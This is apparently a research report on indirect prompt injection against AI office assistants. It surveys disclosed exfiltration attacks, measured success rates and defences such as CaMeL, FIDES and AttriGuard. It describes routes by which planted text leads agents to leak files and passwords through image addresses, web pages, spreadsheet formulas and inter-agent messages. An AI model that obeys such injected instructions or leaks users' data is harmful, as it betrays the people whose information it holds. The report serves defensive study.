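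Approval prompts also work only if users pay attention to them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic says people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. It responded with a sandbox that blocks network access by default and lets Claude work freely inside it, which cut the number of prompts by 84%.

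OpenAI lets company administrators set "parameter constraints", which limit the values ChatGPT may pass to an app and which the software enforces whatever the user clicks. For example, an administrator can require that emails go only to company addresses, or that files be shared only within the company. An administrator can also restrict email searches to approved senders, which would have kept the attacker's message in ShadowLeak out of the model's context. The weakness is again that data can leak from an approved destination. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could email the user's own inbox without approval, and the inbox displayed those messages in a way that could leak data through images, as Willison reports.

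### Google's and Microsoft's measures

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* (June 2025) describes five layers of protection for its Gemini assistant. Three concern output or the user's response to it. Gemini removes suspicious links and cleans the Markdown in its answers, requires confirmation for risky actions, and notifies users about suspected injections.

The cleaning step prevents images at outside addresses from loading, which would stop leaks like EchoLeak, according to The Hacker News (2025), though the user loses some pictures. Removing links is a weaker measure because it relies on Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. An attacker could avoid detection by using a server set up that morning, which may have no bad reputation yet, or a form on Google's own site, which has a very good reputation. OpenAI's exact-address test avoids both problems but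 interrupts the user more often.

In a later post, Google writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". According to daily.dev's summary, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Google's newer defences include fixed rules for cleaning web addresses and for which tools Gemini may use together. Rules on combinations could address a risk that separate permissions for each tool miss, for instance by preventing Gemini from opening a web page after it has read a private file.

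Gemini also checks files for suspicious links and instructions before using the files. Google tells administrators that if Gemini rejects only some files, the user sees the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons". The notice indicates that the answer may be incomplete but doesn't name the missing document.

Microsoft relies on output filters and a content security policy as well. According to trackr.live, Reprompt needed no image because Copilot made the outgoing request itself. A rule covering every address the model writes, rather than only images, would have caught that request.

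### Which controls would have stopped which attacks

Some of these controls block a request, some let the user decide, and others only inform someone. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label only informs. For example, it appears beside the setting that gives Codex internet access and explains the danger, but it doesn't restrict that access. The same settings screen has an allow list, which blocks requests to any site not on it.

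OpenAI's compliance logs record what ChatGPT requested from a connected app and what it received, which can help an investigator work out what an attacker took. The company keeps the log files for 30 days and aims to have 99% of events in them within 30 minutes, but a theft through an image takes seconds. Anthropic says that after a successful injection, the log shows only an authorised request that succeeded, with nothing to mark it as theft.

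The table below lists the main attacks, the controls that would have blocked each one, and the controls that sound relevant but would not have stopped the data from leaving.

| Attack | Route out | Would have blocked it | Would not have blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Image address, relayed by a Microsoft service | Loading no images from addresses the model writes | A list of trusted sites |
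| AgentFlayer (ChatGPT and Google Drive) | Image on a reputable storage service | Exact-address check, Lockdown Mode | Approval only for changes |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT Deep Research) | Web page opened by the agent | Exact-address check, Lockdown Mode | Removing images from answers |
| Rovo | Web page opened by the assistant | Exact-address check | Switching off web search |
| Superhuman | Form on a permitted Google site | Exact-address check | A list of trusted sites |
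| Claude Cowork | Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | Accepting only the session's own token | Exact-address check |
| CellShock (Claude for Excel) | Formula in a cell | Refusing formulas that contact a server | Removing images from answers |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Script on Google's servers | Removing the ability to run scripts | Approval for edits |

The exact-address check would have blocked four of these attacks because each put the stolen data into a newly composed address. A check on the address alone would not have flagged the Claude Cowork upload, because the file travelled in the body of a request to a fixed, publicly documented address. OpenAI claims only that its check guards against leaks "through the URL itself".

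Even a perfect filter on the assistant's chat window and its vendor's servers would have missed both spreadsheet attacks, because Google's servers and Excel sent the data. Either the vendor has to control such requests when the assistant writes the formula or starts the script, or the spreadsheet program has to refuse them.

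## Experiments on how often injected instructions succeed

The disclosed cases show that leaks were possible, but not how often attacks succeed. Researchers publish the attack that worked and seldom count failed attempts. Even the 100% success rate Radware reported for ShadowLeak was for a single refined email.

If the malicious text sits in a mailbox or a shared drive, the assistant has to retrieve it ($R$), follow its instructions ($F$) and get the data out ($O$). The chance of a leak is

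$$P(\text{leak}) = P(R) \times P(F \mid R) \times P(O \mid R, F)$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". Most experiments measure only the middle term, because they put the malicious text directly in front of the model.

### Whether the assistant finds the malicious file

Nobody opened the attacker's email in EchoLeak or the shared document in one version of AgentFlayer. Both attacks depended on the assistant's search retrieving the attacker's text from among the user's own files. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens.

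Many assistants search with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The software does the same with the user's question and passes the closest documents to the language model. In this study it passed on five. If $s_5(q)$ is the similarity between the question $q$ and the fifth-closest genuine document, a planted document $m$ gets through when

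$$\text{sim}(q, m) > s_5(q)$$

Chang and colleagues took 100 questions for each of 11 public document collections, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and planted one malicious document per question. When the document contained only the attacker's instructions, the search never returned it. This makes sense because a text about sending files to a stranger has little in common with a question about travel expenses.

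They then added a short string of words, which a program had chosen to bring the document closer to the expected question. On seven of the collections, this put the planted document among the top five results almost every time. On the harder collections, a longer string typically succeeded for more than 80% of questions. Preparing a string for one question cost as little as $0.21. Larger and newer embedding models were no safer.

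The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the largest collection, the fifth-closest genuine document had an average similarity of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. An attacker therefore does best with subjects on which the company has few good documents.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the attack could steal files. They used emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and wrote ten questions about common subjects in one employee's mailbox. For each question, they wrote a malicious email designed to make the assistant run a script that stole SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other computers. The search returned the malicious emails almost every time. A single agent based on GPT-4o ran the script in 2% to 4% of runs, but when several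 GPT-4o agents shared the work, the theft succeeded in 72% to 80%. A possible reason is that the agent running the code received it from another agent, without the email or the user's question.

The result also depended on the attacker's goal. The single agent that hardly ever ran the script sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in more than 90% of runs. Sending email is a normal task for a mail assistant, unlike running an unfamiliar script.

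These rates depend on the attacker correctly guessing the user's question and the embedding model. A string prepared for a small Qwen model worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, although strings prepared for OpenAI's model did much better on the others. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that also match keywords or re-rank the results with another model, either of which might push the planted document down the list. They also did not attack Copilot or ChatGPT. Still, a company can't rely on the size of a mailbox to keep an assistant from retrieving a malicious email.

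### The same leak in different words

Once the malicious text has reached the model, its wording can determine whether the attack succeeds. In *The Framing Gap*, from August 2026, Rahman and Kim gave six models a dummy secret and told them not to send it anywhere except one trusted site. They then had each model summarise a web page. The model's tools only recorded what it tried to do, so nothing could leak. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave away the secret after reading the poisoned version of the page but not after reading a clean version.

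The first ten kinds of attack were barely disguised. GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of 200 trials, GPT-4o mini in 10% and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5%. Rahman and Kim then reworded the demand so that sending the secret looked like a routine step in the task. With these versions, GPT-4o leaked it in 40% of trials, and in 100% with the two most effective wordings.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 100% figure does not measure how often such attacks succeed against current assistants. The gap between the two results is more useful, because GPT-4o resisted every obvious attack and a test limited to those would have missed its weakness to reworded ones. Rewording the attacks raised the success rate sharply for five of the six models. The exception was Mistral 7B, which already leaked the secret in 26% of the obvious attacks.

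Small changes in wording also affected success rates. Five paraphrases of one effective attack succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would have had about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. But 13 pretexts that Rahman and Kim wrote from scratch failed in all 130 trials. Writing a new attack that works is apparently much harder than adapting an existing one.

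Without the instruction to protect the secret, GPT-4o still leaked nothing in the obvious attacks, and its leak rate for the reworded ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs. This contradicts the explanation that the model refused the obvious attacks and that rewording them overcame its refusal. It probably ignored the obvious demands because they had nothing to do with its task, and followed the reworded ones because they seemed to be part of it. A stricter instruction, which banned sending the secret "in any form", reduced the leaks to none in 120 trials. When Rahman and Kim removed those three words but kept the list of specific bans, the rate rose to 48.8%.

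They also tried some of the reworded pages on the ChatGPT product, which leaked the dummy secret in none of 48 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 7.4%. The test used no connectors and checked only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's answer. It is unclear what protected the product, though OpenAI may have used a different model, a filter or stricter instructions. A rate measured on a bare model can be far higher than the rate for the finished product.

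### What the usual tests leave out

Researchers mostly measure resistance to injection with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test attacks. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, argue that these attacks differ too much for one overall rate to mean much. They classify each attack by nine yes-or-no properties:

- whether the system trusts the source
- whether the attack is spread over several texts
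- whether the user can see it
- whether a person could understand it without decoding
- whether it waits for a condition
- whether it changes the assistant's memory or settings
- whether it concerns the subject of the user's request
- whether it changes which actions the assistant takes, or only their content
- whether the user's own task still gets done

Nine such properties allow $2^9 = 512$ combinations. Across nine existing benchmarks, 19 of the 144 possible pairings of two properties (13%) did not occur in any test. Most tests use visible text in one place that takes effect immediately and does not change the assistant's memory. The white text in PromptArmor's spreadsheets and the instructions that Radware planted in ChatGPT's memory do not fit this pattern.

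A small experiment shows that the choice of attacks can change the measured success rate. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues took 40 office tasks from the widely used benchmark AgentDojo and paired each with one of its attacks. None succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. They then had another model rewrite each attack so that it concerned the user's own subject, depended on a condition and changed only the content of the assistant's actions. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. A filter that used a language model to remove injected instructions reduced this to three, and CaMeL, a design that separates planning from untrusted data, reduced it to one.

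Seven out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 32%. The figure counts changes to the content of an action, which could be data theft, such as sending a file to the wrong person, or something else, such as reporting a false total.

### Leaks through a simulated Google Workspace

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested agents that run permanently on a user's computer. Their benchmark has 406 tasks and covers OpenClaw, the best known of these agents, and two variants of it. They planted dummy passwords and keys in the user's files, then searched for them in everything the agent sent or wrote. To do this safely, they simulated 16 Google Workspace services, including Gmail, Drive and Sheets, and recorded every request to them.

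The simulated services are central to 63 of the tasks. In 26 of these, an email, calendar event or document contains text meant to make the agent reveal passwords. The other 37 don't rely on malicious text. In these, the user asks for something reasonable, such as an emailed summary of a project's settings, and the agent may include the passwords in it. The benchmark counts both kinds of leak as successful attacks, so its success rates partly measure how often agents reveal passwords without an attacker prompting them.

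The 63 tasks belong to a group of 146 about data leaving the agent. On OpenClaw, the attack success rate for this group ranged from 8.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.8% with GPT-5.4. In a separate group of 100 tasks, a document contained text meant to override the user's instructions. For these, the rate on OpenClaw was 17% with Opus 4.6 and 67% with Gemini 3 Flash.

The software around the model changed these results a lot. On SeClaw, a variant with more security controls, GPT-5.4's data exfiltration rate fell from 67.8% to 14.4%, while Opus 4.6's rose from 8.2% to 17.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate in the document tasks also rose, from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues think Gemini's rate rose because SeClaw's tools require the model to fill in set fields, and Gemini entered real passwords in them instead of masking them as it had before. Customers therefore can't assume that a rate measured in one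 product applies to another that uses the same model.

### One attempt and many

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest set of results, from a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

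A per-attempt success rate understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, perhaps on their own account first, because that attacker needs only one success. Reported success rates over repeated attempts are much higher. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A dash means the article gives no figure.

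| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
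| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | – | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | – | 2.0% after 15 |

The tests differ, so only the last two rows allow a direct comparison between models. The Opus 4.6 rows show how much one model's results can vary with its environment. It resisted every attack in the coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, an attacker was more likely than not to succeed within 200 attempts, even with the added safeguards.

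A simple calculation shows why small rates add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

This gives about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500.

The measured rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts. Starting from 4.7%, it gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, whereas the Opus 4.5 test found 33.6% and 63%. The attempts were evidently not independent. Almost any strong attack probably succeeds in some test situations, while others resist many attempts, so an attacker with one fixed target gains less from each new attempt. An attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 people doesn't face these diminishing returns. At an average success rate of 1%, ten of those emails will succeed on average, whether or not the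 results are independent.

Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has the best results in the table. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against it as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This is progress, but a true success rate of about 2% could still have produced no successes if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks. The result comes from Anthropic's own tests and applies to its own software. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. The figures for Opus 5 are a poor guide to either model because resistance to injected instructions depends so little on general ability.

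### Attacks outside the laboratory

A success rate doesn't show how many people lose data, since that also depends on how many attacks criminals attempt. At a 1% rate, a hundred attempts would produce about one theft, and a million about 10,000.

Criminals have taken an interest in AI agents. Niu and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious "skills" on ClawHub, the official marketplace for OpenClaw. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what the agent can do. Unlike a poisoned email, a skill works only after the user or the agent has installed it. The count also doesn't measure how many people these skills harmed.

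The evidence on leaks in office assistants comes mainly from vendors such as Microsoft, which found no real attacks that used EchoLeak or SearchLeak. A successful injection can look like normal use in the logs, so the lack of known victims is better evidence against large, careless campaigns than against a single well-prepared email to a finance department.

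## CaMeL and other designs that track where data came from

Even well-trained models sometimes follow injected instructions, so some researchers design the software that surrounds the model so that a stranger's text can't determine which files the assistant opens or where it sends their contents. Most of these designs use information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and uses ordinary code to enforce rules about where it may go.

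### From two models to CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages but has no tools. The privileged model never receives the text that the quarantined model reads or writes, and refers to it only by a name such as "email summary 1".

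Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a flaw in this division. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the address from the notes, and an instruction hidden there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

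In 2025 the same researchers published CaMeL, which adds a check on the data. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. The privileged model writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools and the quarantined model as the plan requires. It labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it applies policies, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes as small Python functions that examine the call and its labels and then allow or deny it.

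### Tracing one request

Suppose Alice tells a CaMeL assistant, "Summarise the budget file and send it to Priya." A supplier has contributed a sheet to that file, and hidden text in the sheet tells the assistant to open the salary file and email it to an outside address. The privileged model has seen only Alice's sentence, so it might write this plan:

```
budget  = find_file("budget")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this file", budget)
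address = look_up_contact("Priya")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

1. The interpreter finds the budget file and labels its contents. The source is a file that an outsider has written in, and the permitted readers are Alice, Omar and Priya.
2. The quarantined model reads the whole file, including the hidden text. Even if it obeys, it can't open the salary file, because it has no tools. It can only return text, which the interpreter stores as the summary with the same labels as the file.
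3. The interpreter takes Priya's address from Alice's contacts, a source that the policy trusts.
4. The interpreter checks the email against the policy. The address has a trusted source and Priya may read the budget, so the email goes out.

The plan has no line that opens a second file, so no step tries to fetch the salary file and none has to refuse. The hidden text can't add such a line, because the model that writes the plan never reads that text.

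The interpreter does intervene if Alice adds to her request that Priya's new address is in the budget file. The third line of the plan then uses the quarantined model to extract the address, and the hidden text can make that model return the attacker's address instead. But the interpreter has labelled the address as coming from the file. At the fourth step, the policy check detects that the recipient came from an untrusted source, so the interpreter blocks the email or prompts Alice to approve it. The two-model design without labels would have sent the email to the attacker.

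The hidden text can still distort the summary, for example by making the quarantined model leave out a deficit. CaMeL controls who receives the summary but can't ensure that it is accurate.

### What CaMeL costs in use

The AgentDojo benchmark simulates office, Slack, banking and travel accounts. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on it with two models and four kinds of attack.

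| Model and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded | Average time per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, undefended | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 59.8% | 15.5% | 14 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B with CaMeL | 37.0% | 0% | 105 seconds |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but both models completed about 20 percentage points fewer tasks with it. For Gemini, this loss almost disappeared under attack (42.5% of tasks completed with CaMeL and 42.7% without), because the attacks also disrupted the undefended version.

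Like He and colleagues, *SecureClaw* (2026) was testing a rival defence, and it reports a similar pattern. None of 629 attacks succeeded against its adapted version of CaMeL, but the assistant completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Estimates of CaMeL's extra computation vary widely. He and colleagues measured more than ten times as many input tokens with Gemini, whereas *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found 2.8 times as many for the median task with GPT-4o.

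*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered performance by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Ilia Shumailov, who also worked on CaMeL, co-wrote the study.

Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model had to write the plan before seeing any data. An ordinary assistant that opens a budget and finds a reference to a newer version can fetch it, but a CaMeL assistant can do so only if the plan already includes a step for it. The model also needs each tool's output format in advance, so developers have to document it for every tool.

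In a second test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, based on AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. That isn't enough reason for a company to avoid CaMeL's overhead, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and at least one attack succeeded against every model in the large public competition. CaMeL's protection against added steps also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a perfect benchmark score can't guarantee.

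### Who writes the policies

If Priya hadn't been one of the budget's permitted readers in the example, the policy would have stopped an email that Alice wanted to send, and Alice would have had to approve it. In a passage that Willison quotes, CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who face too many approval requests may start accepting all of them.

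Software can supply some labels. For example, the people who may read an email are its sender and recipients, and a shared file comes with a list of people who can open it. Deciding which sources to trust is harder. If ten colleagues and one supplier have edited a workbook, a cautious policy treats all of it as untrusted, and Alice gets more prompts.

OpenAI's option to restrict ChatGPT's emails to company addresses checks only the destination. CaMeL's policies could also stop the salary file from reaching a colleague who isn't allowed to see it.

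CaMeL checks its policies while the plan is running, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines the plan before the assistant calls any tool. It converts the plan into a diagram of every route it could take, then uses a model checker to either prove that no route breaks a rule or find one that does. One rule forbids the assistant from sending a direct message to a recipient taken from an untrusted source. If the checker finds a violation, the privileged model gets a description of it and rewrites the plan. This catches some mistakes earlier, but the company still has to decide on the rules.

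### What an attacker can still influence

CaMeL was designed for a single assistant, and its protection can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The database contained an injected instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinator then pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

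The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies for this test. A policy on who may read applicants' data could have stopped the email, but only if the labels had passed from one agent to the next. The researchers' solution gives each agent one input for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction input. In the test based on AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and to zero with the two inputs.

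An attacker can also exploit choices that the plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their plans must cover many possible situations, and had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. A plan might include a step to close any cookie notice, so an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's site. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

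Branches can leak information too. If a plan emails the auditor only when the budget shows a loss, anyone who sees the email learns about the loss, whatever the message says. This leak is small, like the one through a choice between fixed web addresses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) provides a mathematical model in which such leaks can be ruled out. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the paper also reports that CaMeL's interpreter fails to track some of these dependencies, so a value can keep a trusted label even though untrusted data helped determine it.

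### FIDES and the price of flexibility

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), plans one step at a time, so it can adjust its plan to earlier results. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text under a name and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can send a quarantined model a question about the text and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options.

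Suppose Alice asks FIDES to check her mail for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The quarantined model reads the mail and answers yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. A malicious email can cause a false yes, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

FIDES combines labels by a simple rule. If a text draws on two files $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both can read the result, and everyone who could write in either file counts as a possible source:

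$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

$$\text{writers}(x, y) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

If Alice, Omar and Priya may read the budget but only Alice and Omar may read the salaries, a summary of both can't go to Priya. Under a second rule, FIDES allows actions with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if untrusted text has not influenced them.

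With these rules on, Costa and colleagues found that none of AgentDojo's attacks genuinely succeeded. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planning model could retrieve the hidden text and then follow the instructions in it. The guarantee therefore comes from the rules, and hiding the text mainly lets the assistant get more done under them. With the rules on, FIDES completed 59% of the office tasks, compared with 37% for an ordinary assistant based on GPT-4o. The ordinary assistant completed 75% without the rules.

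The guarantee covers direct transfers of data, but someone who can see which tools the assistant calls may still infer a little about what it has read. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean banning almost any visible action after the assistant reads something private. They have published code and a tutorial, so developers can try the design on their own tools.

### Meta's Rule of Two

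Developers can also reduce the danger without labelling any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise, for example by approving the agent's actions.

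The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes, such as deleting files. For an email assistant, Meta suggests reading only emails from trusted senders, working without private data, or sending only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent's access can also change during a session. It might research a topic on the web, then permanently lose its outside access before it opens company files.

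The rule is easy to explain, and a developer can apply it to an existing product. But it protects users only if the developer classifies the product correctly. Someone who turned off Rovo's web search could have believed that this removed the third property, but Rovo could still open pages. The rule also offers much less protection once a task needs all three properties because, as Meta warns, a user may approve a dangerous action without thinking.

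### AttriGuard asks what caused an action

AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues, lets the assistant read untrusted text and plan freely. Before each tool call, it tests whether the user's request or the retrieved text caused the call. In principle, the test compares the probability of a call $c$ in the real conversation $H$ with its probability in a version $H_0$ where the retrieved text still informs the model but no longer directs it:

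$$\text{control effect}(c) = \log P(c \mid H) - \log P(c \mid H_0)$$

A large value means the retrieved text is causing the action. AI companies generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard instead has a language model rewrite the retrieved text to sound less like a command. For example, "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says to send the report. AttriGuard then runs the assistant again from the same point. It allows the original tool call if the same call appears again and blocks it if it doesn't. When the two runs use the same tool with different details, another language model checks whether the call still fits the request.

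In Alice's case, the email to Priya should remain in the second run, but any attempt to open the salary file should disappear, because her request gives the assistant no reason to open it.

AttriGuard blocked all the standard attacks in AgentDojo. With Gemini it completed 67% of ordinary tasks, far more than CaMeL, and took about 32 seconds per task. But it can't offer a guarantee, because language models do the rewriting and some of the judging. When He and colleagues attacked it using a program built with knowledge of the defence, with 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, the program succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Three other defences failed in 30% to 82% of cases with Gemini.

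All the attacks that succeeded against AttriGuard got the assistant to visit a particular website, which it could treat as a reasonable way to find out more. This is worrying because ShadowLeak and the Rovo attack both sent data out by opening a web page. The test address was fixed and carried no stolen data, but AttriGuard would be safer combined with a check on exact addresses.

### When the user asks the assistant to follow a file

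In the attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets, the user asked the assistant to follow the workflow in an imported sheet. This is the hardest kind of request for all these designs, because the user wants the untrusted text to determine what the assistant does next.

CaMeL's privileged model can't write the steps into its plan, because it never reads the sheet. FIDES blocks many such tasks on purpose. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, for instance, a user may ask the assistant to read a file and carry out the payments or changes it describes, and FIDES blocks this because the file is untrusted. An attacker who can edit a file containing a to-do list only has to add an item, so He and colleagues exclude requests such as completing that list. Under Meta's rule, a person would have to supervise the work if the assistant could also read private data and send it out.

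Alice could copy the steps into her request, which would make them trusted. This works if she reads them first. Pasting them as plain text would also reveal any words hidden in white lettering. But people do paste instructions they haven't checked, as the employee in Anthropic's exercise did.

A better solution is to limit the sheet's instructions to actions that can't send anything out. The quarantined model could match each step to a fixed list of harmless spreadsheet operations. An attacker could then choose the order of the calculations but couldn't add an email or a web request.

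For workflows that need more freedom, a developer could drop the rule about who influenced an action and keep the rule about who may read the data. Costa and colleagues note that the second rule alone doesn't prevent injections but does limit their effect. The sheet could still influence what the assistant does, but the assistant could send the workbook's contents only to people who may already read them. This rule would have stopped the theft of the twelve workbooks only if the software could also check requests made by scripts.

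With both solutions, an attacker can still damage the work. A malicious workflow could put a false growth rate into the financial model, and Alice might not notice before she presents it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" in exchange for security. For an imported workflow, this tradeoff looks worthwhile, because Alice can correct a wrong figure when she finds it.
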